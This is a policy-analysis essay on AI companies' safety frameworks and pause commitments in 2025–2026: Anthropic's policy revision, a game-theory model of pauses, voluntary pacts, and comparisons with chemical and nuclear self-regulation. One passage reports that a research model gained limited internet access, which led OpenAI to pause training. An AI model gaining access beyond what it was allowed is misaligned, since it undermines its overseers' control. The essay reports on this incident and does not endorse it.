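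Meta's revision changed less than the others, though it sounds like a retreat. Meta (2025) listed "Stop development" beside its highest danger level and said development would resume once Meta had identified adequate safeguards. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* drops that phrase but lets development continue at that level only after Meta has put safeguards in place and validated them.

Meta also changed how it decides whether a danger is new. It now asks what people could do with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release does not make the same ability in Meta's model look less dangerous. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous". That is true on these two points, so the reviewers' verdict is harsher on Meta than the text deserves.

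### Karnofsky's and Kaplan's reasons

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of a safety framework in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He explained the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay he published the same day as the new version.

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to protect its weights against state-backed attackers once a model crossed the next danger thresholds. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to this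 pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

This is the most important part of his account, because a threshold works only if the company tests honestly. The more a dangerous result would hurt the company, the more reason it has not to find one. But the same argument supports outside testing at least as well as it supports dropping the promise, since an evaluator with no stake in the company would not have that incentive.

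Karnofsky also argues that a pause might fail to persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping to make chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty a "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He fears that a developer that paused at that point would seem to be raising a false alarm.

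He does not regard the old policy as a failure. He believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without it, because the policy got busy people across the company to prioritize that goal. The goal was hard but achievable, while security against the strongest states was out of reach. His new policy therefore relies on public goals that Anthropic thinks it can meet, and on regular reports about the remaining risk.

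Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competitors. In remarks to TIME quoted by Futurism, he said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google DeepMind (2025) had reasoned the same way a year earlier, calling the security of AI systems a "collective-action problem". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the chief executives of both companies doubted that any developer could slow down alone without help from regulators.

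The promise to pause came with an exception for competitors from the start. In its 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, METR suggested that a developer might keep going if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy allowed for this only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its own clause six months later. METR thus supplied an early version of the exception along with the policy format, and both spread without any law requiring them.

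### The critics' reply

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had described the old one. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the LessWrong forum, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. None of them had told him that it applied only if competitors did the same. He argued that a company that can change a promise whenever it becomes inconvenient has not promised anything. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because they trusted the commitment.

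Karnofsky answered that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, and that his earlier writing had discussed exceptions for competitors. He asked for specific examples of people the promise had misled, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself. The critics are right about that impression, though the text supports Karnofsky, and an outsider would have had to read the exceptions closely to know how little the company had promised.

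A third commenter pointed out that Karnofsky (through his wife) and Dario Amodei stood to become very rich when Anthropic listed its shares. That is a reason to want someone else to check their arguments, though it does not refute them.

GovAI's researchers disliked the revision at first but came to agree with most of it. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. But they thought a real pause would have been a more believable warning because it would have hurt the company, and that a report admitting high risk would attract less attention. They also feared that other developers would drop their promises without adding the new reports. They argued that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pressing much harder for regulation.

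Gallagher concludes more broadly that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". The record supports this more for pause commitments than for safety practices in general. Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had, and Google and Meta made some of theirs stricter in the same revisions. The companies mostly gave up the promise to make a large future sacrifice alone.

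### Two developers and a pause

A game shows why each company might want a pause but still not begin one. Suppose developers A and B each choose between pausing for a year to build safeguards and continuing. Each outcome below has an illustrative score for each company that counts both safety and business, with A's score first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
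| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause, which gives them 3 points each, to a race, which gives them 1 each. But A gains a point by continuing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both continue and end up with 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A clause that ties a lab's pause to what its competitors do can change the result. If lab A reliably does whatever lab B does, B can no longer race ahead while A pauses. B then has to choose between a joint pause, with a payoff of 3, and a race, with a payoff of 1, so it pauses.

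This works only if A can see what B is doing. Let *d* be the probability that A discovers secret training and resumes its own. By training secretly, B gets 1 if A finds out and 4 if A does not, an average of 4 − 3*d*. B gets 3 by pausing, which is better whenever *d* is more than one third. Evaluators with permanent access to both companies would make the promise more effective by raising *d*, even if they could not stop anything themselves.

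The outcome also depends on what the companies do while they wait for evidence. Two developers with clauses like Anthropic's old one would both hold back first and relax only if the other went ahead, so they could end with 3 each. If their clauses were like its new one, both would continue until they had strong evidence that the other was being careful, and they could end with 1 each even though both had kept their word. The drawback of the old approach is that the more careful company may spend some time at 0 before it learns that nobody has followed.

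Karnofsky thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. He believes some companies just behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If B is such a company and prefers a race even to a joint pause, it might score 1 for the joint pause and 3 for the race. A's offer to match B would then have no effect, because B does not want a joint pause. In that case, only outside pressure, such as a penalty for continuing, could bring about a pause. With more than two developers, a single company of this kind could keep the others racing.

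### Joint efforts in autumn 2026

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several chief executives who had said that no company could slow down alone began asking for a collective slowdown. According to Huamani and Chan, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Harder ones would require tests before release or set a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves. The hardest would limit the overall pace of development.

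Amodei also wanted the US government to exempt leading developers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a statute before acting on safety. Aidan Gomez of Cohere opposed the exemption and objected to a few companies setting standards for everybody. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the international cooperation needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic".

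Talks on a standards body had begun earlier. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an American body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the securities industry regulates its own brokers under government supervision. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Elon Musk suggested instead that American and Chinese developers test one another's models.

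Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Somebody also has to set standards, report failures to the people affected and make the company fix them. In the game above, testers make a breach more likely to be discovered, but discovery has an effect only if someone acts on it.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signatories are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, accept independent audits and have a board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means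 of enforcing it. Mark Zuckerberg described the agreement as a start.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in early December the White House's AI task force said developers should have safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses these deadlines. The Seoul deadline suggests that dates can have some effect even without a penalty, but that some of the new committees will exist mainly on paper.

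The Dumfries House Principles came out the same week. They are named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had gathered developers and others about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the ten principles, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the signatories. The signatories promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

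| Joint effort | Who takes part | What it asks for | If a company does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body, under discussion in September | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Tests before release | Not settled |
| Joint Commitment, September | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits, board review | No announced penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles, December | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Safety, honesty, human control | Unclear |

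None of these efforts has yet replaced the promises the companies withdrew. The Joint Commitment covers how companies supervise their models rather than how fast they build them. Its audits could let one developer see what another is doing, which a joint pause would require, but no signatory has promised to stop if the others do. All six signatories are American, so the commitment would not reassure a company worried about competitors in China.

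### Pauses without an agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face attack had changed how developers thought about building larger models safely. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, replied that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

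OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) describes the pause. As a result, OpenAI's frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. Amodei announced on 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

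These cases disprove the simple claim that no developer will pause alone. Karnofsky made the more careful prediction that no leading developer would pause significantly on its own because of a safety framework. Neither company said that its model had crossed a threshold in its framework. OpenAI was responding to a containment failure, and Anthropic's leaders used their own judgment, nine months after giving up the promise that might once have required a pause.

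Outside pressure may also have contributed to the pauses. California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI in September, and employees of both companies had publicly called for a slower pace that summer. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do without such pressure.

They probably had little effect on the danger. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors have not agreed to stop.

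A company that pauses briefly also loses far less than the 0 in the table implies, because customers keep paying for its existing models. OpenAI paused for eleven days and Anthropic for a planned six weeks. Neither has yet paused long enough to find out whether a competitor would overtake it.

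## What a national law adds

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 although no statute required it. A law adds only what would not have happened without it. If nine developers test their models for biological risks under a new law, and eight would have run the same tests anyway, the law adds only the ninth developer's tests.

### A formula for the difference

The marginal value of a law is the difference between what developers do with the law and what they would have done without it, weighted by each developer's share of the risk:

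*V* = Σ *w* × (*p* − *q*)

Here *w* is one developer's share of the total risk, *p* is how fully that developer follows a practice under the law, and *q* is how fully it would follow the practice without the law. Both *p* and *q* range from 0 to 1, and Σ means the results for all developers are added together. If a law moves a developer with 30 percent of the risk from 0.5 to 0.9, that developer contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the sum. A developer with 2 percent of the risk contributes only 0.02, even if the law moves it from 0 to 1.

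Nobody can observe *q* once the law is in force. Researchers have to estimate it from earlier years or from companies the law doesn't cover, and the estimate has to account for every other pressure that would remain without the law, such as pressure from staff, customers and the laws of other countries. The risk shares are guesses too. The formula shows which guess an argument about a law depends on, but it can't settle the argument.

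A law can raise *V* by bringing in laggards, such as the eight Seoul signatories that never published a framework. It can stop developers from backing out of commitments, as four did with their promises to hold back dangerous models. It can also strengthen a weak practice, for example by requiring real tests for manipulation where a developer's document contains only a heading on the subject.

Verification works less directly. A developer that expects investigators to find its incidents has more reason to prevent them. According to California's complaint, investigators learned of many incidents at OpenAI that the company had not made public.

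A national law's drawbacks have to be weighed separately because they aren't measured in the same units as its benefits. Compliance takes staff time and delays products, and companies stop making ambitious promises once breaking one can lead to a fine.

### An invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, ten developers each carry a tenth of the risk, and eight of them already follow a safety practice. A new law brings in a ninth and cuts the share of followers who drop the practice each year from a quarter to a twentieth.

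| Average number of followers | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the law | 8 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| With the law | 9 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Added by the law | 1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

The law adds one follower in its first month and more than four after three years, while *V* rises from 0.1 to 0.43. Someone who studied it after only the first month might call it nearly useless. Most of the three-year effect comes from keeping existing followers. Even if the law had brought in nobody, 6.9 of the original eight would remain, 3.5 more than without it.

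Other assumptions make the gain almost disappear.

| Change to the example | Without the law after 3 years | With the law after 3 years | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| The law brings in nobody, and only 6% a year would drop out without it | 6.6 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Enforcement is weak, so 22% a year still drop out | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| A foreign law already has the same effect | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0 |
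| Developers under the law do only half as much as before | 3.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

The case in the last row is a real worry, since Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a less substantial document to comply with the law than their own earlier policy. In this example, the law would do harm if developers covered by it did less than about 44 percent of what they had done before.

In practice, developers abandon some safety practices much more often than others. All four developers that had promised to pause weakened those promises, while the same twelve developers had a safety framework in both December 2025 and September 2026. SB 53 requires frameworks but not pauses, so it mostly protects the practice that companies were less likely to abandon. The legal deadlines may be one reason nobody withdrew a framework.

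The steady yearly rate is the least realistic part of the example. If developers imitate one another, several may leave soon after a leader does, so a law that keeps the leader from leaving would matter more than the table suggests.

### Responsible Care: a pledge without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt but that for many years had no penalties for members that broke their promises.

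The programme, as King and Lenox describe it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), was much like a safety framework. It contained more than 100 management practices but no required level of pollution reduction. Each firm set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year. The association, whose approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members for persistent failure but had never done so.

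King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those predicted for its size and line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between firms. The model with that control relies on the few firms that joined or left during those years, so it is weak evidence either way. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join.

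That last finding complicates the comparison, since the programme will look worse than it is if firms join because they find pollution hard to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that make a firm more likely to join but should not affect the plant being studied, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase equals almost four years of progress.

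The size of that estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, and it found increases of 7 to 9 percent only in some models. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that membership cut accidents by 69 percent, from 4.3 to 1.3 a year for every 100 plants. This estimate depends heavily on the statistical correction, because before it, members' plants had more accidents than other plants (1.6 against 1.1 per 100). It is also statistically significant only at the loosest conventional threshold.

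Their explanation is still plausible. An accident damages the firm's own plant and raises its liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution that no law limits requires new equipment and brings the firm little in return. Similarly, leaks of customer data lose AI developers business, while stolen model weights mostly endanger other people. Voluntary practice should therefore be stronger against data leaks, and a law would add more against the theft of model weights.

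From 2005 the programme required its members to be certified by a third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. The Illinois audit, which will check whether a developer followed a framework it wrote itself, could prove similarly ineffective.

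These studies suggest that a pledge without penalties may not change *q*. They don't measure what a law adds, because members and non-members had to obey the same environmental laws.

Laws that require companies to write their own plans have a better record. Fourteen American states passed such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Like SB 53, these laws set neither the goal nor the method. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared about 31,000 plants and found that those covered by the laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others. But federal law already made these plants report their releases every year, so neighbours and officials could see whether a plan had worked. Nobody publishes a comparable yearly figure for the danger of an AI model.

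### INPO: a pledge with a regulator behind it

In 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil drilling.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO around 2011 |
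|---|---|---|
| Members | About 160 of some 1,500 chemical firms | All 26 nuclear utilities |
| Who checks | The firm itself | A team of about 20, partly staff from other utilities |
| How often | Once a year, on paper | Every two years, with two weeks at the site |
| Who learns the result | The trade association | The chief executives of all 26 utilities |
| What happens to the worst | Gentle pressure and offers of help | The lowest grade triggers a shutdown |

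INPO grades each plant from 1 to 5 and reads the grades to the chief executives in private. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. The grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance, according to slides from a CSIS presentation. The public never sees the grades, but INPO tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, when it finds serious problems at a plant.

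In the 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of its maximum output and shut down automatically seven times a year. Thirty years later it produced 91 percent and had no automatic shutdowns. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility belonged to it, which left no comparison group, and the accident had also led to stricter federal regulation.

King and Lenox attribute much of INPO's success to the regulator, the NRC. They report that INPO twice showed the NRC its findings on a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". James Ellis, a former head of INPO, said at CISAC, a Stanford research centre, that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient". The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, said that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive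 than anything the NRC does", so the regulator also depends on INPO.

Self-policing has failed where the regulator stepped back. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" during the 2008 financial crisis. Also in 2008, a dam broke in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. Federal officials had left the handling of this waste to the power companies' own voluntary plan.

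INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Only one of the nine start-ups in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors had joined its programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026 (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Several of the others said they might join later, but all of them have to obey the regulator either way. A standards body founded by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have the same trouble recruiting start-ups and foreign developers, and at present no regulator would oversee those that stayed out.

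The nuclear comparison also makes AI safety look easier to coordinate and enforce than it is. Utilities mostly sold power in separate regions, so they lost little by helping one another, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. A reactor needs a government licence to run and stays in one place, but a model's weights can be copied in minutes. Inspectors also knew roughly what a well-run reactor looked like, while AI evaluators still disagree about what result should stop a release.

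### What people want from a law

Advocates of light regulation think that *q* is already fairly high, that legislators would set poor standards, or both. Dean Ball, for example, argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. An essay in City Journal goes further and calls self-regulation the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes September's voluntary pact between six developers as "in many ways a positive step". Londoño does not favour secrecy, though. When the government declined to publish its testing framework, the Cato Institute ran his response under a headline saying that this "won't reassure anyone".

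Critics expect *q* to fall. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* predicted in 2024 that without enforceable standards for everyone there would be a "race to the bottom". Tom Wheeler, a former communications regulator who co-wrote it, has since objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Joint Commitment lets companies decide how far their own oversight reaches. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight to back the pact.

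Evidence from the chemical industry supports the critics on dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, which include most of the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover. But laws that let plants write their own plans reduced pollution, which supports Ball on method.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, agrees with Ball that policymakers probably should not write the technical standards. But she objects to letting the companies under audit write them, and points to American accounting, where a non-profit board of specialists writes the rules and the SEC oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

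Another compromise, recommended in a Lawfare article, is an industry body under federal supervision, similar to the one that polices American stockbrokers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, replies that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. INPO's history supports both views, because its inspectors did work that the regulator could not match, and the regulator supplied the threat of enforcement.

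The developers also want different things. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new federal agency | Yes, possibly by assessors assigned at random |
| OpenAI | Wants CAISI to be the government's main tester; does not address whether it could stop a release | Yes, in every state law |
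| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly, at first on whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator that licenses models | Outside testing as part of the licence |
| Meta | Rejects review before release; would give officials partly trained models and technical staff | Not mentioned |

Mark Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want independent tests before release. These three companies already let outsiders test many of their models, so a law that only required tests would change little for them. They disagree about whether officials should be able to block a model, the power most likely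 to change what a developer does.

Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree about which government should write the rules. Anthropic opposes a federal law that overrides state laws unless it is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. OpenAI would let state laws develop into a national standard while leaving national security and highly technical reviews to the federal government. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement to have a safety framework. That would remove SB 53's requirements without replacing them, although the European rules would still apply to developers that sell in Europe.

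### Whose law matters

A national law adds little if a law elsewhere already produces the same conduct. South Korea's safety duties, for example, start at the same computing threshold as California's. The few models thought to exceed it in May 2026 came from xAI and OpenAI, which California already required to assess and reduce severe risks. The Korean law may cover more models than these, but its maximum fine of about $20,000 is unlikely to change an American company's plans.

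Yet overlapping laws can matter a great deal together even when each one seems redundant. In the invented example, suppose that California and the EU have equivalent laws and that either alone would keep 7.7 followers after three years. Repealing one would change nothing, but repealing both would lose 4.3 followers. If there were a 20 percent chance that the EU would suspend its law, California's law would save an expected 0.2 × 4.3, or about 0.9, followers. That insurance is worth having because the EU has already postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI.

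California, where several developers are based, has powers over them that a foreign market lacks. Its officials can subpoena documents, protect employees who report a danger, and demand reports on models that a company uses only internally. A developer can't avoid this by not selling a product in the state. It would have to move, and its researchers might not follow. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and is also a huge market, so a federal law could probably add more than any other law. It could also take away more by overriding state laws. China's law matters most for Chinese developers, which have fewer other reasons to write a safety framework.

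A jurisdiction with a large market but few developers has to rely on the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford's conditions for this effect include a large market, a capable regulator, politicians willing to pass strict rules, a target that can't easily move away (such as consumers), and a product that is expensive to make in separate versions. The EU meets most of these fairly well for AI, though its AI Office has yet to fine anyone. Whether separate versions are too expensive depends on the safety practice.

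Suppose a developer can earn $4 billion a year in a large market and $200 million in a small one. One rule requires it to remove dangerous biology from the training data, which would cost $300 million if applied worldwide or $1 billion if it trained a separate model. Another rule requires a stricter filter on the finished service, which would cost $50 million in lost business as users leave if applied worldwide, or $10 million if applied in one country.

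| Rule | Large market ($4 billion) | Small market ($200 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training data | Changes the model for everyone | Withholds the model |
| Add a filter | Adds it only there | Adds it only there |

Labs apply a country's rule worldwide only if the country is a large market and the rule requires a change made during training. A small country can get a local filter, but if it asks for a different model, labs won't offer it a model at all.

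### When companies stay away

Developers have withheld products before. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. Italy is a much smaller market than the EU, but it was enforcing a European law, and regulators in other member states were following the case.

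Meta conceded less. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming models for images and text in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The licence for the first of them, released that September, excluded people and companies based there. American developers also stay out of some markets for reasons other than safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so China's test for 31 kinds of bad content has no direct effect on them.

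Withholding a product can protect people from harms they would suffer as users, such as misuse of their personal data, but it does much less to protect them from catastrophes. A model that helps someone abroad build a weapon or attack a power grid is just as dangerous to a country that banned it, and the country's own defenders can't use it. Licences don't stop criminals from downloading open weights either. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a Californian research centre, makes the general point that no jurisdiction "can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist", although it can still regulate how people use them.

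A small country gets the most from duties that are easy for a developer to meet. It could accept the framework a company has already written for California or the EU, as a failed Illinois bill would have done with the European rules, and require the company to report incidents that affect the country's residents. It could also test models in its own language, where a developer's safeguards may be weaker and foreign regulators are unlikely to check.
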